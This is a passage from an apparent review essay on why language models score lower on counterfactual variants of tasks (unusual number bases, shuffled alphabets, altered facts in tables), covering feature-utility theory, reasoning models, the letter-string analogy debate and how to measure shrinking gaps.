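A network with room for only three features uses them all for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network with room for four also learns the rare task's first feature, which covers 70 per cent of what there is to learn about that task. The gap between the two tasks can therefore be very wide at one network size and much narrower at the next, even if the training method stays the same.

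Making a rare task more common in the training data can also help a model learn it. If the rare task made up 25 per cent of the examples, its first feature would rank second, and the three-feature network would learn it. Huang and colleagues suggest that giving a model more examples of a task may take fewer resources than enlarging the model. The order in which a model learns tasks also depends on their complexity. A complex task spreads its contributions over many features, so a model may learn it after a rarer but simpler one.

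### Why a small model does not catch up

A small network can fail to learn the rare task even after many examples, because it never finishes learning the common ones. Each training example adjusts the parameters to improve the answer on that example, so common tasks keep changing the parameters as long as some part of them remains unlearned. When an example of the rare task arrives, the network shifts a little towards it, and the common examples that follow push it back.

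In the simplest case that Huang and colleagues analyse, one neuron serves two unrelated tasks, one common and one rare. If the neuron has learned a small amount of the rare task, G common examples in a row reduce that amount to about e^(−2ηG) of what it was, where η is the size of each training step. If η = 0.01 and the next rare example comes after 100 common ones, about 14 per cent is left by then.

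A rare feature survives this only if it has a higher utility than the weakest common feature that could take up the same space. In the table, the weakest common feature in a three-feature network has a utility of 0.102, so the rare feature, at 0.080, is left out. In a four-feature network that served only the common task, the weakest feature would have a utility of 0.058, so the rare feature replaces it.

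The researchers checked this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplying the missing examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks gained a little from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to continue improving. In a separate run, training for ten times as long did not help networks that were too narrow for a task.

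### A test in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models from the open OLMo family at five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. They inserted two tasks that were unlikely to occur in that text. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a number from 0 to 99, without showing the models these numbers. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label that depends on whether the first token's number is smaller. In the modular addition task, they are followed by the token whose number is the sum of their numbers, with any hundreds dropped. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half, so memorising the training pairs would not be enough.

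The frequencies ranged from about a thousand examples in every batch of text to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at lower frequencies than smaller ones and also did better on unseen pairs. In modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies progressed from memorising pairs to solving new ones.

In the comparison task, models of every size improved in step with their general command of language when examples were fairly frequent. When each batch contained only one example, the smaller models fell behind one by one, each levelling off at its own error rate.

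This is better evidence about task frequency than the number bases or ciphers could give, because the researchers set the frequencies themselves and trained otherwise identical models. Its main weakness is that the largest model had four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Huang and colleagues also did not test models trained for unusually long. They present their account as part of the reason size helps, alongside what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses data.

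Separate evidence suggests that models learn skills in a regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Different models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Models mostly learned individual steps before tasks that chain them together. This supports the idea of a learning curve, but rarity may not explain why models learn some tasks late. Sorting in reverse alphabetical order, for example, can be done by sorting and then reversing, so a model might learn it late because of the extra step and not because the task is rare. Liu and colleagues ordered their tasks by composition, not frequency, and their results do not separate the two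 explanations.

### What reasoning training changed

If the gap comes from training on next-word prediction, reasoning training might narrow it, because it rewards correct answers rather than likely next words. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on a September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

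The comparison covered common and rare versions of five tasks: decoding shift ciphers, encoding into Pig Latin, forming acronyms, applying a linear formula and sorting words. The five older models did much better on the common versions of at least some tasks. o1 scored about the same on both versions. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy, and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent.

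McCoy and colleagues point out that scores this close to 100 leave no room for a difference to appear, so they made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, it did about equally well on shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden sentence was probable, but better on 13 when the sentence was less probable.

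OpenAI reported how many "thinking tokens" o1 produced while working out an answer, but not what they contained. o1 used far more of them on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common versions, though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. On the other three tasks, the token counts were almost the same for both versions. Nearly equal accuracy is still an advance even if it takes more tokens, but the extra tokens could matter when time or computation is limited.

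The probability of the answer still affected accuracy more clearly. In the cipher task, o1 was right 47 per cent of the time on the least probable sentences and 92 per cent on the most probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest this bias towards likely text may arise when the model writes out its reasoning, when it chooses between lines of reasoning, or both.

The o1 result supports this view, because a gap that had seemed to come from the training method largely disappeared from the original tests within about a year. But the gap reappeared on harder items, which people who think models will always be less reliable in unfamiliar conditions would also expect. *The Table Says Otherwise* reports a similar pattern in newer models, with gaps near zero for reading a single cell and much larger gaps for questions that combine tables.

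### Wider coverage and abstract competence

The work on model size concerns tasks that occur in the training text, if only rarely, whereas forecasts about unfamiliar settings concern conditions that a model may never have encountered in training. A model that learned to add in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 but still failed in base 13 would have wider coverage, but only through a separate skill for each base. A model with abstract competence would use a single procedure that takes the base as an input, so it could also add in base 13.

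The utility argument does not settle which of these a larger model acquires, because its mathematics assumes that different tasks share no features and so learning one never helps with another. The OLMo experiments have a similar limit. They used new test pairs but kept the modulus the same, so a model that had learned to add modulo 100 was never tested on adding modulo 90. Good scores on unseen pairs show that the model had found a rule, but not that it could adapt the rule to a different modulus.

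One reply is that a wide enough variety of rare tasks pushes a model towards abstract competence, because a network that has to handle many bases can save space by learning one procedure for all of them instead of storing one for each. The idea of utility extends to this case. If twenty bases each make up 0.4 per cent of the examples, a feature that serves only one of them has little value, but a feature that serves all twenty applies to 8 per cent of the examples, the same share as the rare task in the table.

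The clearest support comes from experiments on small networks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained networks to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in the prompt. Each rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training rules all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on rules from the training region. Above it, they did about equally well on all rules, including those pointing the opposite way. The number of training rules, which the researchers varied from 4 to 2,048, also affected the results. Some networks fitted only the rules they had trained on, some handled new rules from the same region, and some handled rules from anywhere.

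So abstract competence can emerge from incomplete coverage, but the coverage in this experiment was nearly complete. In ten dimensions, most directions are close to a right angle from any given one, so a region reaching out to 120 degrees contains about 94 per cent of them. But even networks trained on a 45-degree region, which contains less than 1 per cent, showed some ability beyond it. Goddard and colleagues also found that the specialised networks beat a general statistical method on tasks like those they were trained on when the prompt held few examples. Training that mostly rewards performance under familiar conditions may therefore favour a specialised solution.

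Increasing a network's size can either help or hinder it in learning a general procedure. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports that a network approaches the general solution on new tasks once the number of training tasks passes a threshold, which was about 2,900 for a small network and about 23,000 for a larger one. This is probably because a larger network can store more tasks separately before it has to find what they share. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found that training on a wider range of modular arithmetic tasks led networks to solve unseen ones, but that deeper networks lost this ability if training went on too long. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks past the threshold also keep moving closer to the memorising solution as training continues.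 If these results carry over to language models, adding parameters without adding variety to the training tasks could lead a model to memorise more cases without generalising any better.

Language models seem to benefit from training on varied tasks. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 programs that each generate endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. They gave four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, reasoning training on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem, then tested them on 50 other kinds. All four did better on the new kinds after training on more kinds. Even one program can generate unlimited problems, so the quantity of data does not explain the improvement. The experiment does not show what the models learned, which might have been general habits such as checking their work. It is still the most direct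 evidence here that training on many tasks helps language models with tasks they weren't trained on.

That help has limits. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on generated mathematics problems. The models improved on harder problems of the same kind, much less on problems that combined two skills, and little or not at all on problems that needed a different strategy. In one such case, the model learned to count words by going through cases, but the test called for overcounting and subtracting the excess. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results on programming problems that combine skills, but near-zero scores on problems with qualitatively new behaviour. These failures are a reason not to extend the view to every kind of unfamiliar setting, though they are not direct evidence against it as it applies to base 9, where only a condition changes and the strategy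 stays the same.

Researchers have also looked inside models for shared procedures. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found in *Assign and Add* that small networks use the same component for modular addition whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or through variables. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model, which suggests that sharing increases with size.

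But a model can reuse a mechanism across conditions and still show a large counterfactual gap, because the mechanism may be a shortcut. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave a model with 9 billion parameters examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and located the parts that add the extra 1. The model used the same parts for letter ciphers and for addition in base 8. In base 8, it appeared to add in decimal and then correct the result, but it failed to make the full correction in more than 80 per cent of the sums that needed a carry.

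### What the view predicts

If the gap reflects how far a model has moved along a learning curve, existing gaps should close in a predictable order. Performance in bases 8 and 16 should catch up with base 10 before performance in bases 9 and 11 does, and popular guitar tunings should catch up before obscure ones. The order should be roughly the same in models from different companies. Adding examples of a rare variant to the training data should close its gap without a larger model. If a gap stayed equally wide after both an increase in model size and the addition of such examples, on problems of comparable difficulty, that would count against the view.

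These predictions hold whether models are widening their coverage or acquiring abstract competence. The two possibilities imply different results on conditions invented after a model's training has ended. If models only widen their coverage, each new condition should open a gap about as wide as the old ones once were. If varied training leads them to learn procedures that work across conditions, the gap on new conditions should also shrink from one generation of models to the next. Retesting new models on the 2023 tasks cannot show which is happening, because the tasks have been public for years and may be in the training data.

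Suppose the contributions in the earlier example continue in the same pattern, 1/25, 1/36 and so on, without end. Under the utility rule, the error on both tasks then falls towards zero as the network grows, and so does the difference between them. But the error on the rare task stays about 3.4 times as large as the error on the common one, the square root of 0.92/0.08. Error here means the part of the task that the network has not captured, not the share of wrong answers. If something similar holds for language models, their progress would support the middle version of the lasting-limit view.

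## The view that the gap measures added difficulty

A third view is that models score lower on counterfactual tasks because the altered versions are harder in ways that have little to do with the ability under test. For example, someone adding in base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and someone using a shuffled alphabet has to look up the order of the letters instead of knowing it by heart. If these extra demands cause the errors, the gap doesn't show that a model's skill at addition or analogy is specific to the default version.

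### Competence, performance and auxiliary demands

The argument relies on a distinction between competence and performance that Noam Chomsky made famous in linguistics. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a paper on the theory of cognition, describes competence roughly as what someone can do under favourable conditions, and performance as what they do when other factors interfere. For example, someone who can read will still fail a reading test if their view is blocked.

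Wu and colleagues accept that people may need time to show their competence, and the same might be true of models. They suggest that the worked examples of addition in some of their prompts gave models more room to work, but a gap remained in some bases. These examples also show a model how to carry in the new base, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more room to work from the effect of instruction.

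*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) describes a task demand as a feature of a test that creates challenges unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a task demand, because the solver must also interpret a story. Larger numbers also make the test harder, but handling them is part of arithmetic. Psychologists who study children have long worried about task demands, since a young child may fail a test only because the question was confusing or there was too much to remember.

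Hu and Frank suspected that extra demands would affect weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding test for each. In the more demanding grammar test, the model had to say which of two sentences was more grammatical. The less demanding test compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, so the model did not have to understand a question. For analogies, models either produced an answer or chose one from a list.

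Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the difference tended to be smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the Pythia models, however, the difference hardly changed with size on most of the tests. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

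These experiments did not change any default conditions, so they show that extra demands can hide an ability but not that those demands cause counterfactual gaps. They still affect how we should interpret a shrinking gap, because if larger models cope better with extra demands, their gaps will shrink even if their skill at the procedure was never the problem. People who think models gradually learn rarer variants also predict shrinking gaps, so we can't tell from the trend alone which explanation is right.

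### The dispute over letter-string analogies

Researchers have debated extra demands in detail using letter-string analogies, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because they think the rule is "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer i j k e also fits the example, under the rule "replace the last letter with e", but researchers usually mark it wrong.

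In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better overall, with odds of a correct answer about 1.8 times the students'. It also did well on three other kinds of analogy. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a broad ability to solve analogies without being trained on them.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have met similar puzzles in its training text. They wrote new versions with this shuffled alphabet, which they included in the prompt:

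x y l k w b f z t n j r q, followed by a h v g m u o p d i c s e

They also changed the size of the step, so that a letter might move two places instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent on four of the six puzzle types, while 121 students did about as well on the new puzzles as on the originals. GPT-3 still did fairly well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where the answer contains only letters already in the puzzle. According to Hodel and West, the original study's first author had expected people to find the new versions much harder too.

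Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always used a step of one position. Across all alphabets, including the ordinary one, people averaged 75 per cent correct, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with shuffled alphabets and worse still with symbols. When Lewis and Mitchell directly asked GPT-4 for the letter before or after a given one, it was almost always right, so it seems to have understood the new order.

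### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these puzzles require solvers to convert letters into positions in the shuffled alphabet. That means counting, which language models are known to do badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One of the puzzles was:

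q a h v becomes q a h m. What should k w b f become?

In the shuffled alphabet, v is the 16th letter and m is the 18th, so the last letter has moved two places. The letter f is 7th and t comes two places later, so the answer is k w b t. GPT-4 wrote a program to find the positions of the letters, used them to work out that shift, and wrote a second program to apply the same change to the new string. The prompt had not mentioned code or positions.

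The researchers compared GPT-4 with 99 people on one-step puzzles and 97 others on two-step puzzles, and found no significant difference between people and GPT-4 with code. Their list of errors implies that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 one-step puzzles and 30 of 60 two-step puzzles. People averaged 51.5 per cent on the two-step puzzles.

The published version of the reply, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), adds several controls. GPT-4 without code scored 21.7 per cent. The version with code scored 22.5 per cent when the researchers told it not to use code, so the improvement with code did not come from another difference between the versions. Step-by-step reasoning without code helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. It was also right only 10.8 per cent of the time when asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet.

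Code improved GPT-4's score while the alphabet stayed the same, which is good evidence that GPT-4 could often work out the analogy but failed at another part of the task. Its errors on one kind of two-step puzzle, extending a sequence, support the same explanation. GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong because it assumed a step of one without using code to check. It used code to measure the step in the one it got right.

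But GPT-4 could match people and still have a counterfactual gap. Measuring the gap would have required testing it with code on the ordinary alphabet as well, where code might also have raised its score. Counting doesn't explain every error either. With code, GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles that asked it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, although 16 of its answers followed a different rule that fitted the example too. About 39 per cent of the human errors examined in Lewis and Mitchell's first study also followed a valid alternative rule.

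### Further tests of people and models

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, disputed the claim that the puzzles require counting. In one of their examples, which uses the same shuffled alphabet, b f z t becomes b f z n, and the solver must change p d i c in the same way. To get p d i s, the solver only has to notice that n comes after t in that alphabet and s comes after c, and doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter.

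They are right about what the puzzle requires, but a model might still try to count, or have trouble looking up a letter while also working out the rule. GPT-4 succeeded when asked directly for the next letter, which suggests that the lookup alone was not hard for it. Perhaps the difficulty lay in doing both at once without written working. Lewis and Mitchell's results don't rule this out, because they used only simple prompts and left step-by-step prompts and reasoning models to later work.

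They also tested people and models on digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with one blank cell. The solver has to find the pattern and fill in the blank. In one variant they moved the blank from its usual place at the bottom right, and in the other they replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Usual version (%) | Blank moved (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
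| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 scored 33 points lower when the blank was moved, although this variant doesn't require finding positions in an alphabet. GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine of the researchers' checks. Difficulty with counting letters therefore can't explain all of these gaps. Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference, so unfamiliar symbols alone are not enough to produce a gap.

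A supporter of the added-difficulty view could reply that moving the blank introduces a different demand. When the blank is in the last cell, the model only has to continue the text, as it was trained to do. Hu and Frank treat tests that resemble a model's training as less demanding. But if a test's difference from the training text counts as an auxiliary demand, the view can explain any gap and no longer differs from the claim that the model's skill is specific to the default version. To make the view testable, its supporters need to name the demand in advance and show that it also causes errors in the default condition.

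The later study also found that people did worse when letter puzzles required them to generalise further, for example by applying a rule about letters to numbers. With one such generalisation, people's accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent and GPT-4's from 45 to 27 per cent. People also did much worse when these puzzles used symbols instead of letters. With three generalisations, people scored 26 per cent and GPT-4 scored 20, and changing the alphabet made little difference to either. The contrast between steady human scores and falling model scores was therefore clearest on the easiest puzzles.

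### A comparison with children

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave simple letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models. Each puzzle came in three versions, one with the Latin alphabet, one with the Greek alphabet and one with an invented list of symbols. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and the symbols were a secret code.

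| | Latin (%) | Greek (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children on puzzles in the Latin alphabet but 19 points lower on puzzles in symbols. The children's accuracy did not fall with symbols. If symbols made the puzzles harder for everyone, we would expect it to fall, since the children had more trouble than the adults even with the Latin alphabet. Any added difficulty must therefore be specific to models, or at least much greater for them.

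The researchers looked for such a difficulty by asking models to name the letters or symbols one or two places before or after a given one. All the models did worse at two places than at one, which may explain some of their errors. But Claude 3.5 did about equally well on this test in all three alphabets, while its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68 to 46 per cent. Models could apply rules about repeating a letter in any alphabet, but often failed at rules that depended on symbol order. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models could not flexibly apply the idea of an alphabet as an ordered list to unfamiliar symbols.

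The test conditions differed for children and models. The researchers limited the models' answers to ten tokens, which left no room for written working. The models also read the Greek letters as names such as "alpha", while people saw the letters themselves. But the models received a worked example that people did not, and their prompts included their earlier questions and answers so that they could learn during the test. The ten-token limit is the most serious problem for conclusions about competence, because a model might have solved more puzzles if it could have written out the order of the symbols.

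Human scores are most useful here for checking the puzzles. Hodel and West use them this way and warn against using them to decide whether a model can reason. They point out that adults would probably beat children on these tests, but that wouldn't show that children can't reason by analogy. If people do equally well on both versions, the altered version is not much harder for people, but it may still place an extra demand on a model.

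### When people show a gap too

People also do worse on some tasks under unusual conditions. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) studies how prior beliefs affect logical reasoning. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. People tend to judge such arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion.

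An earlier version of the study, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), reports the same bias in people and models. Both made simple inferences fairly reliably, and content had only a modest effect on them. Content mattered more in the Wason selection task, where the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. Both people and models did better with realistic rules, such as one about who may drink alcohol, than with abstract ones, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other".

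These results bear on the deduction task of Wu and colleagues, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell by 16 points when the premises contradicted common sense. People would probably have lost some accuracy there too, so the gap alone doesn't show a weakness peculiar to language models. But a human gap doesn't show that unfamiliar content merely adds difficulty. People may have a general grasp of logic that their beliefs interfere with, or their skill at logic may depend partly on familiar content. Either explanation could also hold for models, and comparing their scores with people's can't settle which is right.

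### Separating added difficulty from missing competence

A better test is to remove the suspected demand while keeping the changed condition, and see whether the gap remains. Researchers have to remove the demand under the default condition too, because doing so may raise both scores. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on the ordinary alphabet and 60 per cent on a shuffled one, and that these scores rise to 97 and 92 per cent when it has room to write out its working. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 5, so lack of room for working explains most of it. But the model still makes almost three times as many errors with the shuffled alphabet, and either some other demand or default-specific competence must account for the difference.

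The help must leave the changed condition in place. Code that turns letters into numbers might remove it, because it replaces a strange alphabet with a familiar sequence. Giving a model more time to reason is a cleaner test. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles that Webb and colleagues had used. On one-step puzzles, its accuracy rose from 89.3 per cent at low effort to 99.2 per cent at high effort. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, but because no score can exceed 100 per cent, the gap at high effort was at most 0.8 points on one-step puzzles and 2.7 points on two-step puzzles, where the model scored 97.3 per cent.

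More reasoning therefore removed most of GPT-5.4's remaining errors on the one-step puzzles. It can't explain the whole improvement since GPT-4, because GPT-5.4 scored far higher than GPT-4 even at low effort. The puzzles had also been public for more than two years, so later models may have been trained on them. Long and colleagues also used only one shuffled alphabet.

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by adding the suspected demand to the default version. Hodel and West did this by using larger steps with the ordinary alphabet, which lowered GPT-3's accuracy on most kinds of puzzle. The larger steps may therefore explain some of the drop in their hardest version, which also shuffled the alphabet.

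An error caused by an auxiliary demand is still an error for someone relying on the model. A model that understands an analogy but miscounts the letters will fail whenever the task requires counting and it has no way to compensate. A tool doesn't help if the model doesn't use it, as when GPT-4 failed to check the step size in nine out of ten puzzles. To predict reliability, developers therefore need to test a model with the tools and time it will have in use. The cause of the errors still helps predict where else they will occur. A model that is bad at counting will also make mistakes on familiar tasks that involve counting, and better tools may fix them. A model whose skill is specific to the default version will make mistakes under new conditions even with all the tools and time it needs.

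## Whether the gap closes in newer models

All three views allow the counterfactual gap to narrow as models improve, so a narrowing gap alone does not favour any of them. They differ over whether models will keep making more errors under rare conditions than under familiar ones. Testing this requires a measure that does not shrink merely because scores are approaching 100 per cent.

### How to measure a shrinking gap

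Suppose an old model scores 90 per cent under the default condition and 50 per cent under a changed one, and its successor scores 98 and 85 per cent.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | 40 | 13 |
| Error rate under the changed condition divided by error rate under the default | 5 | 7.5 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.20 | 2.16 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% in the old model to 98% in the new one under the default condition, and from 50% to 85% under the changed condition. The gap has therefore fallen by two thirds, from 40 percentage points to 13, but the ratio of error rates has risen from 5 to 7.5. The difference in log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, has hardly moved. The odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 under the default and 1 to 1 under the changed condition for the old model, and 49 to 1 and about 5.7 to 1 for the new one,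 so the default odds are roughly nine times as good in both cases.

These measures diverge because accuracy has a floor and a ceiling. The gap can't be large if a model fails nearly everything or gets nearly everything right. To see how strong this effect is, suppose a changed condition divides every model's odds of success by nine.

| Default accuracy (%) | Counterfactual accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
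|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 1.8 |
| 75 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 |
| 98 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 7.8 |
| 99.5 | 95.7 | 3.8 | 8.7 |

The handicap is the same in every row, yet the gap grows from 9 points to 50 and then shrinks to 4. The gap among strong models would therefore shrink even if models were getting better at the task in general but no better at coping with the change. Similarly, a widening gap among weak models may mean only that their scores have risen above the floor. Guessing raises that floor, as in the two-option chess task of Wu and colleagues.

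Log-odds have drawbacks too. The assumption that a condition divides the odds by a fixed factor comes from exam statistics, and no theory of language models implies it. Log-odds are also infinite at 100 per cent accuracy, and close to that point a single mistake changes them a lot. Small tests make this problem worse, because a model that answers 61 questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate of nearly 5 per cent.

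Someone deciding whether to hand a task to a model needs the gap in percentage points, because it gives the number of extra errors per hundred cases. The ratio and the log-odds are more informative about whether models have become less dependent on the usual conditions.

### Questions that need more steps

ContraTable, the test that *The Table Says Otherwise* introduced in June 2026, uses a database of football transfers and an altered copy. In the copy, countries have different capitals, clubs have different stadiums and players have different birth dates, but the tables are still consistent with one another. The researchers asked the models 214 matched questions about each version and told them to use only the tables. Some questions require reading one cell. Others require joining tables, for example to link a player to a country. The hardest also require selecting or comparing several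 rows, such as finding a player's latest transfer before a given date. Here are the scores of four of the ten models, with accuracy on the original database first and on the altered one second.

| Model | One cell (%) | Joined tables (%) | Several rows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 |
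| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 / 96.7 | 89.9 / 69.6 | 66.2 / 55.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 / 68.9 | 78.5 / 35.4 | 40.5 / 31.1 |

GPT-5.4-Mini's gap grows from 0 to 10 to 19 points as the questions need more steps. The researchers conclude that models fall back on familiar facts when the reasoning gets harder, but GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose gap rises at every level. In six of the ten, the gap is widest for questions that join tables. Even for GPT-5.4-Mini, the trend between the two harder levels depends on the measure. When it had to join tables, it made 4 errors on the original database and 12 on the altered one. On the hardest questions, it made 17 and 31. The ratio of error rates therefore fell from 3.0 to 1.8, and the difference in log-odds fell from 1.21 to 0.88. The better models began to lose accuracy once a question needed a second table, but it is unclear whether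 still longer questions add to that loss.

The test also shows a floor effect. Before Llama-3.1-8B was trained to follow instructions, it scored 5.1 per cent on the original database and 0.9 per cent on the altered one, a gap of about 4 points. After that training, it scored 68.2 and 43.5 per cent, a gap of about 25 points. The earlier gap was small because the model's score on the original database was already near zero, not because the model was more faithful to the tables.

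ContraTable changes facts but not procedures, so it measures whether a model answers from the data it is given or from memory. The researchers read many of the models' explanations for wrong answers and found appeals to real-world knowledge, but they left counting how many wrong answers matched the original database for later work. They also did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the two commercial models they tested are cheap, fast versions, not their makers' best. The results may therefore overstate the gap for a top model that reasons step by step.

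Arithmetic in an unusual base involves no such conflict with facts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, using numbers of one to ten digits. The base-7 prompts explained that digits run from 0 to 6 and that columns carry at seven. Each model had 32 tries at every problem. All eight solved every base-10 addition at least once. On average, a model failed all 32 tries on 40 per cent of the base-7 multiplications.

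That contrast changes both the base and the operation, and long multiplication is hard in any base, so we can't tell from it how much the base contributed. Within base 7, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model left 6 per cent of three-digit multiplications unsolved, but 74 per cent of four-digit ones. Some of these failures may be unfinished answers, because the researchers cut answers off at 10,240 tokens and those for base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391.

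Repeated tries help to show whether a model lacks a procedure or uses it unreliably. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 8 per cent of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first try, but solved 98 per cent within 32 tries. Random guessing could not achieve this, because each sum has hundreds of possible answers. The model evidently had some ability to add in base 7 but applied it unreliably. It never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. Both cases look like near-total failure when scored on one try, but checking and retrying would help much only with the additions.

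### The effect of size

ContraTable includes three pairs of models that differ mainly in size. The figures below combine all 214 questions.

| Model | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17.8 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.7 | 1.7 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 17.3 | 1.6 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12.1 | 1.7 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.34 |
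| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3 | 1.2 | 0.44 |

In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the larger model did better on both databases and its gap was about a third smaller. Measured by odds, however, the altered facts handicapped the larger model almost as much as the smaller one. This resembles the invented example in which the gap falls while the handicap stays constant. It is also consistent with the middle version of the lasting-limit view, which holds that models remain less reliable in unfamiliar conditions even as all error rates fall. In the Llama pair, the larger model also did better on both databases, but its gap was wider on every measure. Both Llama models failed more than half of the original questions, so part of the widening in points is a floor effect. Three pairs of small models are weak evidence for any general rule.

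The larger model also had the wider gap in a test of altered mathematical rules. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite competition problems so that each one states a false rule and asks for a solution that follows it. For example, to count the divisors of 12 = 2² × 3, one normally adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. Under the altered rule, one adds the results instead, so the required answer is 5. In the researchers' example, the model did not follow the new rule and answered 6.

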